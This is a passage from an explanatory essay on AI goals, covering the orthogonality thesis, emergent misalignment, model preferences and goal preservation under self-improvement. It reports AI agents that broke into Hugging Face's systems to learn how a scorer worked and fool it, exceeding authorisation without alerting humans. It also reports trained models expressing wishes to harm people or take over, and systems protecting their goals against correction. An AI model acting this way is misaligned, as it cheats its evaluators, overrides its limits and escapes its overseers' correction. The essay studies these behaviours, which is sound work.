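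That vagueness matters more the harder the system optimizes. A maximizer would look for whatever takes the fewest resources to make and still counts as diamond, which would probably be a borderline case. Turner says that his AI does not have to maximize diamonds. If its goal were only to make plenty of them, it could make ordinary ones and might never have to determine whether carbon-14 counts.

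## Whether greater intelligence would bring particular goals

An AI might give up a goal even if the goal kept its meaning through every change in the AI's world model. People sometimes decide that an old ambition was silly and drop it. Many writers expect a superintelligence to do the same with a silly or cruel goal, but it would not have to if the orthogonality thesis is true.

### Bostrom's thesis

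The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), he holds that a mind could in principle have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it was. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. His examples of final goals include counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and making as many paperclips as possible. The word "almost" allows for a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

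This is a claim about which minds are possible. Bostrom adds in a footnote that it might still be hard in practice to give a superintelligence a particular goal.

Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis* also defends the stronger claim that minds with strange goals are no harder to design than others. Suppose aliens offered us a million dollars for every paperclip we made. We would have no special trouble working out how many paperclips each plan would produce and which plan was best. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake would face the same questions, so its strange goal would not make it any less capable. The claim excludes impossible goals, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd.

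A third claim is that people are likely to build such minds. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, predicts this in *The Problem* (2024), calling superintelligence "very likely" to pursue the wrong goals.

### Why possibility is not a forecast

We can't infer from Bostrom's thesis how likely an AI is to have a goal people could live with, because that depends on how developers choose its goal and how often they succeed. Suppose there are a million possible goals and people could live with ten of them. If developers picked a goal at random, they would have one chance in 100,000 of getting one of the ten. If they aimed for one of the ten and succeeded half the time, they would have one chance in two. Every goal is possible in both cases, so the thesis is consistent with either.

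*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people often confuse these claims, partly because many take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". In the post's small poll, 14 of 16 respondents thought the thesis implied little or no relationship between intelligence and goals. The result is shaky because 10 of 13 respondents to a differently worded poll chose answers about what is theoretically possible.

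The post also lists reasons to expect a relationship between intelligence and goals. Most developers want an AI that people can live with, and a system might be unable to understand social life well without developing something like a sense of responsibility. But Bostrom thinks it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as counting sand, than one with human values. In that case, how people build AI systems would also affect the systems' goals, but in an unwelcome way.

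*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) gives a careful version of the thesis, in which being very good at choosing means to an end doesn't guarantee that an AI will care about human welfare or the moral good. Step 3 of the argument for conflict depends on this claim, but it also needs evidence about the goals AI systems are likely to have.

### A chess engine that plays to lose

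The usual argument for the thesis comes from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who held that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. A woman who learns that the last bus leaves at nine will hurry only if she wants to catch it. If Hume was right, an AI could learn every fact without acquiring a new final goal.

A perfect chess engine is playing White against an opponent who wants to win. White has moved the pawn in front of the king's bishop one square, and Black has moved the king's pawn two. If White now moves the pawn in front of the king's knight two squares, Black can give checkmate at once with the queen. The engine would use this fact to avoid the move if told to win, or to choose it if told to lose.

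Losing at chess is much harder if the opponent is also trying to lose, because the engine then has to force the opponent to checkmate it. But the programmer can build such an engine with a very small change. An ordinary engine scores +1 for giving checkmate and −1 for receiving it, then works backwards from the final positions to find the best move. If the programmer swaps the two numbers, the same search finds the best moves for losing. More knowledge of chess would make this engine better at losing, and no fact about chess implies that it ought to win.

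The chess engine is a limited example, though, because it can only process chess. A mind that could think about everything might wonder whether losing was worthwhile.

Bostrom argues that his thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs can motivate an agent by themselves. A strong enough desire could outweigh those beliefs, or a very intelligent agent might never form them.

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, objects that intelligence cannot work without a rich set of values. An agent with a single goal would face endless possible plans, obstacles and side effects, and no computer could check them all. People avoid this problem because their many values direct their attention to what is relevant. Heylighen thinks language models do the same with values they absorb from human writing. He argues that a language model asked to design a paperclip factory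 would never suggest human flesh as a raw material.

Any intelligent agent needs some way to ignore most possibilities, but it need not be a moral one. An engineer who rejects human flesh as a raw material because it contains hardly any metal can move on just as quickly as one who finds the idea monstrous. Yudkowsky similarly argues that an agent can do science well without valuing knowledge for its own sake, as long as it sees that science will help it make paperclips later. Heylighen may still be right about what today's language models absorb, but that would be a result of how developers train them and would not show that other kinds of mind are impossible.

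### Seeing what is right and being moved by it

Moral realists believe that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks. Some expect a superintelligence to discover this and change its goals. Their favourite example comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about all his future pain except pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this was irrational, even if the man made no mistake about the facts.

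A blog post called *the orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* extends the example to AI. It argues that if a fully rational person would see that Tuesdays are nothing special, a mind vastly more intelligent than any human should see that paperclips are not worth pursuing. The blogger sees no reason why such a mind would miss moral truths just because nobody can observe them, since it would have to understand mathematical truths, which nobody can observe either. He puts the chance that the orthogonality thesis is true at about 50%.

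Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, points out that this hope needs three things to be true:

1. There are objective moral truths.
2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn them.
3. Any such agent that learned them would act on them.

He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order", and philosophers dispute every part of it. If each of the three parts independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance of all three being true would be about 51%.

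A commenter on the blog post disputes the second part, arguing that false mathematical beliefs may eventually lead to contradictions but false moral beliefs don't seem to. The man who ignores future Tuesdays, for example, can be consistent. The commenter compares our possible beliefs to a spider's web with many centres, each a coherent set of views. Reasoning takes us towards a nearby centre, but the truth may be at another. The blogger replies that reasoning can also reveal new truths, as when someone realises that a goal was never worth pursuing.

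Experience is unlikely to bring particular goals either. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem shows how evidence can make two agents' predictions converge, but an AI that thought suffering didn't matter could predict the tides as well as anyone, and could also predict what people would say about suffering. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) cites evidence that language models already understand human morality well, and concludes that nobody should simply assume a superintelligence's understanding of it would be primitive. This makes an AI more likely to know what people consider right, but not more likely to care about it.

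Whether it would care depends on the third part of Häggström's list. Many philosophers accept that anyone who sincerely judges an action to be right is at least somewhat motivated to do it. This could be true and an AI could still not care, because it could predict our moral judgements perfectly without making any of its own.

The realists need the much stronger claim that moral truth would motivate any mind that understood it. They can insist that an AI without this motivation doesn't really understand morality. Yudkowsky replies that this makes no difference to what the AI can do. Bostrom also allows that an AI might lack a faculty needed to fully understand moral truth and still be a superb planner. He had already written in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) that a superintelligence might easily surpass us in moral thinking, to the extent that ethics is a matter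 of thinking, but that its designers would decide its original motivations.

### Kant's argument

Immanuel Kant tried to connect knowing what is right with being motivated to do it by grounding morality in rational action itself. On his view, to act for a reason is to follow a rule, and a rational agent must be able to want everyone to follow the same rule. He gives the example of a man who borrows money by promising to repay it when he knows he can't. If everyone did this, nobody would believe such promises, and the man couldn't borrow money this way. He is therefore following a rule that he couldn't want everyone to follow. If immorality is a kind of inconsistency, a superintelligence should be good at avoiding it.

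But a paperclip maximizer could want everyone to follow the rule "make as many paperclips as possible". Kant's test stops an agent from making an exception of itself, but an agent can want something strange for everyone without doing that.

Kant also argues that every rational being must regard its own existence as an end in itself, and that the same reason applies to all other rational beings. People may well think of themselves this way, but a paperclip maximizer would melt itself down if that produced more paperclips.

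A follower of Kant could reply that such a machine isn't a rational agent. The philosopher David Enoch answered arguments of this kind in 2006 by imagining a "shmagent", which does much of what an agent does but lacks whatever is supposed to commit agents to morality. A shmagent might not meet Kant's standard of rationality, but it could still be capable of running a factory.

### Müller and Cannon's objection

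Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. They also accept that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. But they think the two claims are true only under different senses of "intelligence", so they cannot be combined to support a conclusion.

They argue that an intelligence explosion would produce *general* intelligence, like ours but greater. The orthogonality thesis is about *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal. Programs that play Go already have superhuman instrumental intelligence, but they threaten nobody because they consider only the board. To become dangerous, a Go program would have to take into account facts outside the game, such as that it can't win if someone turns it off.

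Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for ways to carry out orders, with a general, who keeps asking which battles matter. They argue that a program able to think as widely as the general could also reflect that keeping promises is better than breaking them, or that some things matter more than the game of Go. They find it arbitrary to suppose that a program would think this widely but never reflect on such questions.

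Häggström replies that the program could consider these thoughts but need not agree with them or act on them. If "better" means "wins more games", then keeping a promise is not better when it makes no difference to the game, and an intelligent program would see that. If "better" means "breaks fewer of the Ten Commandments", the program could agree that keeping promises is better and carry on as before. To decide whether to replace its goal, it needs a standard for comparing goals, and its only standard is the goal itself. Müller and Cannon's own example fits this reply rather well, since their general gives up a battle to win the war and never considers changing sides.

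Häggström allows that an AI might change its goal for other reasons. In one of his examples, a more powerful AI whose goal is to preserve ecosystems can read a paperclip maximizer's code. It threatens to destroy the maximizer and every paperclip it finds unless the maximizer adopts that goal, and promises to keep a heap of 10^17 paperclips safe if it does. Agreeing results in more paperclips, so the maximizer rewrites its goal. Cases like this refute the claim that an intelligent agent could have a given goal in any environment, but not the claim that it could have that goal in some environment. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) therefore distinguish between the two claims.

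This is a good answer for an AI with one clear final goal, but Häggström admits that it is somewhat circular, because it assumes that such stable goals are possible. He suggests that people change their aims partly because they are confused about what they really want, and that a superintelligence with a clear goal would not share this confusion. But a trained AI might be as confused as we are, and reflection could then change its goals.

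Häggström borrows Stuart Armstrong's picture of an AI's goal moving through the space of possible goals as the AI reflects. If the orthogonality thesis is true, the goal could end up almost anywhere. If the Tall Order is true, it can end up in only one place. There might also be a limited number of end points, in which case developers would have to start the AI near a good one. Müller and Cannon give a reason to doubt that a general intelligence would keep its first goal, but no reason to think that its next goal would suit us. They also warn that a badly designed AI with only instrumental intelligence could still do great damage.

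### When the AI is right and people are wrong

Suppose the realists are right, and a superintelligence discovers the moral truth and acts on it. It might conclude that the suffering of farm animals matters more than the pleasure of eating them, and close the farms. Its goals would then be better than ours, but it would still come into conflict with everyone who wants to eat meat. It would also be misaligned, unless "what humanity would want" means what people would want if they knew better. Similarly, abolitionists had better goals than slaveholders, and their dispute helped bring about the American Civil War.

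Häggström discusses a more extreme case, which Bostrom raised in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. If only pleasure has value, an AI that acted on this truth would turn all the matter it could into "hedonium", the arrangement that produces the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Human brains are far from the best arrangement, so it would replace us too. Bostrom suggested a compromise that would leave the Milky Way for people and other animals and use the rest of the accessible universe for hedonium. This would spare only about one galaxy in a hundred billion. But people could insist on it only if they could choose the AI's goals, because an AI that had to maximize pleasure would have no reason to spare the Milky Way.

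The blogger who doubts the orthogonality thesis says that if it is objectively good to kill us, we should be killed. Müller and Cannon think that calling such an outcome a "risk" would misuse the word. Both responses address whether the outcome would be bad, but the people involved would presumably resist it even if it were good.

The AI might also discover that using force is wrong. Many moral theories limit what anyone may do to people, even for a good cause, and an AI that followed one of them might try to persuade people to stop eating meat without forcing farms to close. So discovering moral truth could lead to conflict or prevent it, depending on what that truth was.

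People would also struggle to tell an AI with better moral understanding from a dangerous one. An AI that had found a moral truth we reject would tell us we were wrong, but so might one that was mistaken or lying, and no program can check a moral argument the way Lean checks a mathematical proof.

### Whether intelligent people are kinder

The political scientist Majid Rafizadeh made the hopeful case for general readers in Arab News in October 2026. He says the most intelligent people he meets also tend to be among the kindest. He argues that they are better at seeing other people's point of view and recognizing the long-term harm of violence. He suggests that a superintelligence might find cruelty inefficient. Like Vinge, he argues that machines need not share the ambition that evolution gave people.

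Rafizadeh presents this as a possibility and says that he isn't using the usual definition of intelligence. If intelligence is defined to include kindness, any intelligent machine will be kind, but a machine that is only a brilliant planner may not count as intelligent. The argument that a machine won't inherit our ambition because it didn't evolve as we did applies equally to our compassion. Whether cruelty is inefficient depends on how much the victims can do about it.

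Many capable people have also had terrible aims. Eight of the fifteen men at the 1942 Wannsee Conference, which coordinated the murder of Europe's Jews, had doctorates. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom the blogger quotes, argues that the Nazis with doctorates and professorships were mostly second-rate, with a few exceptions such as Werner Heisenberg. But Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark had each won a Nobel Prize in physics before they led the campaign against "Jewish physics". When the psychologist Gustave Gilbert gave intelligence tests to the leading Nazis on trial at Nuremberg, all scored above average, and Hermann Göring scored 138.

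These examples show that intelligence doesn't guarantee decency, but they can't show whether intelligent people are kinder on average. Even if they are, the reason may be that most people start with some sympathy for others, and intelligence helps them act on it. Intelligence also makes a swindler better at fraud. So a correlation between intelligence and kindness in humans is weak evidence about a mind that may have no sympathy to begin with.

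The blogger has two replies to the example of intelligent psychopaths. The first is that even psychopaths care about their own suffering, so intelligence might at least make an AI care about its own. But evolution gave people and animals a strong dislike of pain long before anyone was intelligent, so this is weak evidence that intelligence produces that dislike. The second is that people often fail to do what they have most reason to do, and a fully rational AI would not. This assumes that psychopaths see a reason to care about others and don't act on it, but many may see no such reason.

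Rafizadeh also mentions AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's proposal to build "maternal instincts" into AI, so that it values people's well-being as a mother values her child's. This hope is different because developers would need to build in such instincts only if they couldn't rely on intelligence to produce them.

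## What goals trained AI systems have shown

If intelligence doesn't supply an AI system's goals, they must come from its training. But training only determines what the system does in the cases that training covers. Suppose a company trains a system to write software and rewards it when its programs pass automatic tests. One system might aim to write programs that work, while another aims to pass the tests. As long as the tests are good, the two behave identically and earn the same rewards. Their behavior first differs on a task where a test is faulty or no honest solution exists. If a few training tasks had faulty tests, the system that aimed only to pass would score slightly higher.

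The same training record can therefore fit different goals, and researchers have to see how a system behaves in new situations to tell which one it has. Pachocki considers this the fundamental challenge of alignment. In one common method, a second AI compares a model's actions with a written set of principles, and training rewards the actions that fit. He says this method can be very effective in the average case but also brittle, because it depends on which situations the training covered and how the model generalizes from them.

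### A character from human writing

Developers build a language model in two stages. In *pre-training*, the model learns to predict the next words in a vast collection of text. In *post-training*, developers adjust it to respond as a helpful assistant. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who all work at Anthropic, argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that the goals people see after post-training come largely from pre-training.

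To predict how a story continues, a model has to keep track of what the characters know and want. If a clerk in a novel has been stealing from the till and an auditor walks in, the clerk's next line depends on his fear of discovery. By learning to predict millions of such documents, a model learns to imitate a wide range of real people, fictional characters and fictional robots. Marks and colleagues call these *personas*. Post-training then selects one of them, the Assistant, and refines it. On this account, the Assistant's goals are those of a character, and people can describe them in the terms they use for each other.

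Some odd behaviour in AI models may come from the text they were trained on. A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. In another test, researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a phrase about hiding its secret goal. The model continued that the goal was making paperclips, philosophers' favourite example of an arbitrary goal. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in post-training encouraged this goal. The model more likely learned to associate it with AI from the many stories about dangerous AI in which it appears.

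Marks and colleagues cite experiments by Tice and others in which adding descriptions of badly behaved AI to the pre-training data made the finished assistant behave worse, and adding descriptions of well-behaved AI made it behave better.

### Emergent misalignment

The persona account also predicts that training a model to do something will make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would do it, and that the model will then act like that character in new cases.

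Betley and colleagues reported the best-known evidence in 2025 and published it again in 2026. They trained a language model to write code with security flaws in response to ordinary programming requests. When asked about unrelated subjects, the model then expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. The training may have had this effect because a programmer who secretly plants flaws is more likely than others to be malicious.

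A calculation with invented numbers shows how the inference could work. Suppose the model starts out treating the Assistant as 98% likely to be competent and ethical, 1% likely to be careless and 1% likely to be malicious. An ethical programmer would write a given piece of insecure code 1% of the time, a careless one 30% and a malicious one 50%. By the rules of probability, the chances change as follows:

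| | Ethical | Careless | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 98% | 1% | 1% |
| After one insecure program | 55% | 17% | 28% |
| After two | 3% | 26% | 71% |

If the user had asked for insecure code, perhaps to teach a class about security, all three characters would be about equally likely to write it, so the chances of each character would stay the same. Marks and colleagues report that a model trained on the same insecure code does not become broadly misaligned when the requests ask for it. Two models can learn to produce the same code and end up with very different apparent goals. Marks and colleagues doubt that training is always as close to this kind of updating as the calculation suggests.

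Other groups have found the effect with much less technical material. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes follow-ups that used bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports, with models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. The effect appeared even with a *rank-1 adapter*, a small add-on that changes one of a model's tables of numbers by a pattern built from only two lists. For a table with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, researchers would adjust 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million. Such a small change could hardly create a new set of goals, but it could easily strengthen something already in the model.

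*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7% and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. The researchers then took a pattern of activity connected with honesty from the original model and added it to the retrained one. The honesty score rose above its original level, and the rate of misaligned answers fell to between 20.8% and 24.2%, depending on the method. The pattern still worked, which suggests that the model had become less honest even though it represented honesty much as before. This is evidence that a system's goals can change while the relevant concept stays in place, so step 3 does not require step 2.

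The effect also varies from question to question. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity on a question before the harmful training helped predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. They also varied the learning schedule, but found no strong example of a model that learned the narrow task equally well without becoming as broadly misaligned. Ordinary training seems to keep arriving at similar goals, even though many goals may fit the same training data in principle.

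These experiments mostly measure answers to questions, and a model that talks about conquest might not attempt it. Researchers also deliberately gave the models bad training. The results show that training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can change its answers on unrelated subjects, but they don't show which goals ordinary training produces.

### Another agent behind the character

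Some people think the Assistant is only a mask that the network wears. A popular drawing shows the network as a *shoggoth*, a many-tentacled monster from horror fiction. On this view, the network has its own goals and plays the Assistant because doing so serves them. Since the network is not a character from human writing, its goals could be very different from human ones.

At the opposite extreme, the network runs the Assistant the way an operating system runs a program, and has no goals of its own. Marks and colleagues also describe a middle position. For example, a system trained to keep users talking might learn to switch personas whenever a user seems bored. None of the personas needs to have the goal of keeping the user's attention, but the system as a whole behaves as if it had that goal, so even a careful study of each persona would miss it.

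Training can produce goal-directed behaviour that doesn't come from a human character, since AlphaZero learned to win at chess without seeing a human game. It is unclear whether something similar happens inside language models. If the persona account is complete, knowing the Assistant's character should be enough to predict what the system does in a new situation. A hidden agent would be more likely if the system kept pursuing the same aim whichever character it was playing, or when it was playing none, especially if the aim made no sense for any human character.

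Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual markers that separate a user from an assistant. The model continued the text as if the request were part of a computer file, much as a model without post-training would, and wrote no poem. This counts against a strong version of the shoggoth view, because the model showed no sign of a goal when it wasn't writing as the Assistant.

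In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a text in which a person tosses a coin to choose the Assistant's next task. Heads meant a simple probability problem, and tails meant helping to poison a city's water. The text stopped just before the result, so the model was writing the person's words, not the Assistant's. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. The preference appeared across 50 versions of the test. Before post-training, the same model treated the two results as about equally likely.

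This could be because the network has preferences of its own, because it habitually predicts stories that turn out as the Assistant would like, or because the Assistant's traits carry over into other characters. The preference itself is hardly alien under any of these explanations. Marks and colleagues conclude that their observations don't show which one is right.

A hidden agent that played its part perfectly would also behave like a sincere character until it had a reason to stop. Looking inside the network may help tell the two apart. In GPT-4o, for example, researchers found a pattern that controls emergent misalignment and is also active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Another study found that fewer than 1% of the features it examined were specific to the post-trained model. But researchers may be better at interpreting patterns that come from human writing, in which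 case they would tend to overlook evidence of anything else.

### Measuring what models prefer

Researchers can also test whether a model's choices are consistent by asking it to choose between outcomes. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) did this with 23 models and 500 descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The models compared two outcomes at a time, and the researchers swapped the order of the options to cancel out any tendency to choose the first one.

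They then tried to give every outcome *x* an average value μₓ and a variance σₓ², which allows for inconsistent answers. The chance of choosing *x* over *y* should be

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. Suppose every variance is ½, *x* is worth 1 more than *y*, and *y* is worth 1 more than *z*. The model should then choose *x* over *y* 84% of the time, *y* over *z* 84% of the time, and *x* over *z* 98% of the time. If a model's choices were arbitrary, the first two figures would tell us nothing about the third.

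The formula fitted larger models better. A model that chose at random would have circular preferences, such as preferring *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*, in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. For the largest models, the figure was below 1%. They also valued some events according to how likely those events were to lead to others they valued. When they answered open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option they had ranked highest more than 60% of the time.

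Some of the preferences were disturbing. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. These exchange rates come from fitting a curve to the value of *N* lives in each country:

value = *a* × ln(*N*) + *b*

If two countries have the same *a*, then one life in the first is worth *e*^(*g*/*a*) lives in the second, where *g* is the difference between their values of *b*. A ratio of ten to one requires a *g* of 2.3 when *a* is 1, but only 0.23 when *a* is 0.1. A model whose choices depended little on the number of lives could therefore show an extreme exchange rate because of a slight preference between countries.

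The preferences a model shows also depend on how researchers ask about them. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) asked models to compare countries in pairs, with and without a neutral answer. A ranking of countries appeared without the neutral answer, but the scores were more even when it was included. The paper concludes that such preferences are largely a product of the method. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) found that asking a moral question in several ways revealed contradictions that a single wording would have hidden.

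A neutral answer suggests that the preference is weak, and an AI system acting in the world can often avoid making the choice. The forced choices could still be meaningful, because someone who says she doesn't mind whether she has tea or coffee may take tea every time. More recently, *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) used 150,000 queries to compare 106 models with human survey data, and found a stable core of values in the advanced models. This is compatible with the earlier criticism, because wording can change individual answers while their average hardly moves.

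Mazeika and colleagues also found that more capable models had more similar preferences, which the researchers think may come from training on overlapping data. The larger models generally preferred not to gain power by force, although a few capable ones did not share this preference. Many of the models' biases resembled human ones. For example, their political views clustered on the left, and the larger models, like people, discounted future money at a higher rate over short delays than over long ones.

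### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

A better test of a system's aims is what it does when it can act. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was an unplanned test of this kind. OpenAI let two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, examine about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and written reasoning. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents' main goal was to learn how an automatic scorer would judge their work so that they could fool it.

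Each agent had to break into a test program using one particular weakness. Agents were told that any other approach would fail, but an estimated 30–40% of the programs could not be broken into that way. On those tasks, as with the software company's faulty tests, an agent could not get a passing score by doing the job as intended, and many agents tried to get one another way.

The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour:

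| Reason, with several allowed per agent | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared resources or login details | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Following an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

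These figures are rough because the investigators didn't have time to check the classifications closely and found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. Still, the agents treated Hugging Face's systems as a possible source of clues, and harming the company doesn't seem to have been their goal.

Wanting a high personal score doesn't explain everything the agents did. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chances but might help the rest. Several of these volunteers believed they had already been disqualified, so they had little to lose. Another agent hesitated because it still had time left. After a fellow agent pressed it to keep its promise, it appears to have gone ahead, reasoning that fairness required it to. One researcher noted that developers had trained the agents to cooperate in certain cases. An agent might have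 been seeking its own success, the success of agents like itself, or the group's approval, and much of the record is consistent with all three.

The agents knew that nobody had authorized what they were doing. Of the 533 agents active on the message board once the attack gathered pace, more than 90% joined in. One refused because it considered the activity malicious. Another noted that the attack was out of scope, then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In their search, the investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which an agent did so.

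Pachocki says the only boundary the agents kept was against manipulating people. Wijk and colleagues found that one agent considered emailing a researcher to ask politely for access to some data, and asked the other agents for consent. One of them vetoed the idea as a form of manipulation, and the first agent dropped it. The agents ruled out a polite email but continued to break into a company's servers. Someone who avoided manipulating people out of respect for them would surely have objected to the break-in too. The agents could apply the rule to a new case similar to those it covered, but they did not extend its purpose to a different kind of harm.

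The investigation did not cover how training had produced this behaviour or whether the agents would have done anything worse. About 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had not intended to release. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had already recorded 44 cases in which major developers' agents went against what their users wanted, escaped from a test environment or made up results.

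### Correcting the failures

Developers have had some success reducing failures they can identify. In an August 2026 study by Anthropic, automated researchers mitigated all ten of the failures they targeted. If AI systems can do this reliably, developers could correct problems much faster, which would matter a great deal if AI were rapidly improving itself. But somebody first has to notice a failure and find a way to measure it, so success on ten known problems is much weaker evidence about situations no one has thought to test.

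Pachocki says that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, thanks to methods OpenAI had long been developing. His essay gives no figures for the improvement, and he warns that progress in alignment may not keep ahead of progress in intelligence. Later in September, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the planned public release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had failed in a broadly similar way. OpenAI caught the problem before release this time, but the alignment improvements in GPT-6 Astra had not prevented it in GPT-6.1 Astra.

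### Whether the failures look alien

The agents reasoned much as human students might. They faced an impossible exam, found that others were cheating, and decided that this made it acceptable. They were loyal to their group and gave way under pressure. People also bend their principles to suit their goals, which Pachocki fears hard training will teach models to do. The persona account predicts that dangerous behaviour will come from recognizable traits such as ambition, resentment or paranoia, and dishonesty about a test fits easily among them.

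But human-sounding reasoning is weaker evidence of human-like thinking than it looks. A language model learns to write reasons from human writing, so its reasons will tend to sound human even if the process behind its behaviour is very unlike human thought.

The agents' actions were stranger than their writing. A student might cheat on an exam, but few would spend days helping hundreds of strangers attack a company over a score with no effect on their lives, or give up their own chance of passing to learn how the grader works. Exams, cheating and self-sacrifice are all familiar to people, but the agents gave the score unusual weight compared with everything else. Long training on automatically scored tasks could plausibly produce that imbalance, although the investigators did not examine whether it had.

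AI systems may also behave like neither a human character nor a hidden schemer. *The Hot Mess of AI*, a February 2026 study on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, examines whether they will fail by pursuing unintended goals or by taking nonsensical actions that serve no goal. The July attack had elements of both. The agents kept working on the scorer for days and divided the labour among themselves, which looks like the pursuit of a goal. Yet many joined the break-in at Hugging Face with no clear idea how it would help, hoping to find something useful.

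In a February 2026 publication, five months before the attack on Hugging Face, Marks and colleagues expected that much more post-training could give models goals that don't come from any character. They suggested this is more likely if developers train systems for work that no human does, such as running factories in hundreds of places directly from sensor data. Post-training grew substantially in 2025, but they did not have the impression that the persona account had become less useful by the end of that year.

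## Whether goals would survive repeated self-improvement

Even if developers gave an AI system exactly the goals they intended, its successors might have different ones after fifty rounds of recursive self-improvement. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro asked in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* whether self-improving systems would still behave as intended after many generations (Omohundro, 2007).

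### Why a system would protect its goals

Omohundro expects an intelligent system to protect its goals when it changes itself. In *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he imagines an agent that loves books and an arsonist who tries to give it the goal of burning them. The agent refuses because it still loves books when it makes the decision and can foresee that its future self would burn them. It would be just as careful about its own changes, because a small mistake in its goal would affect everything it did afterwards. Omohundro therefore thinks these systems would study themselves closely and work out exactly what their goals are before changing anything.

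Bostrom calls this *goal-content integrity* and treats it as a case of instrumental convergence.

The argument assumes that the agent judges the future by the goal it has now. If it judged the future by whatever goal it would have then, it would do best to adopt one that is easy to satisfy, such as wanting the sky to be blue. Omohundro also allows for some odd exceptions. An agent might delete parts of a bulky goal that it never expects to use, or it might give itself a desire for revenge and make that desire known, because a threat it wants to carry out is a better deterrent.

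This kind of protection works equally well for good and bad goals. A system that wants people to flourish would try to pass that goal on, and so would a system that wants high test scores, even if its developers were trying to correct it. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* (If Anyone Builds It) accepts that some people become kinder as they learn more about themselves, but points out that a serial killer might only become more disciplined.

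A trained AI system might not have goals clear enough to preserve as it improves itself. If its goals are those of a character learned from human writing, it might not try to preserve them, since people often welcome changes in what they want. For example, someone who doesn't like children may decide to have a child, knowing that parenthood will change her priorities.

### Trusting a successor

A system trying to preserve its goals may not know how, because its successor is supposed to be more capable and it can't work out in advance everything the successor will do. *Embedded Agency* (2019) uses the term *Vingean reflection*, after Vernor Vinge, for trusting a future self to pursue your goals intelligently even though you can't predict exactly what it will do. Similarly, people who hire a lawyer can't predict her arguments, but they have reasons to think she will argue for their side.

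Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed in 2013 that an agent that reasons by proof has a hard time justifying a successor like itself. Suppose an agent acts only when it has proved that an action is safe, and it wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. It can't check each of the successor's future proofs, so it has to accept in general that whatever the successor proves is true. If both use the same axioms, the agent has to trust its own proof system.

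A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 rules this out. Let B be the statement "this bridge will hold", and suppose the agent accepts the rule "if I can prove B, then B is true". The agent can construct a sentence L that means "if L is provable, then B is true", and then reason as follows:

1. Suppose L is provable. The agent can check proofs, so it could also prove that L is provable.
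2. From L and the fact that L is provable, the agent could prove B.
3. By the rule the agent has accepted, B would then be true.
4. So if L is provable, B is true. This is exactly what L means, so the agent has now proved L.
5. L is therefore provable, and B follows.

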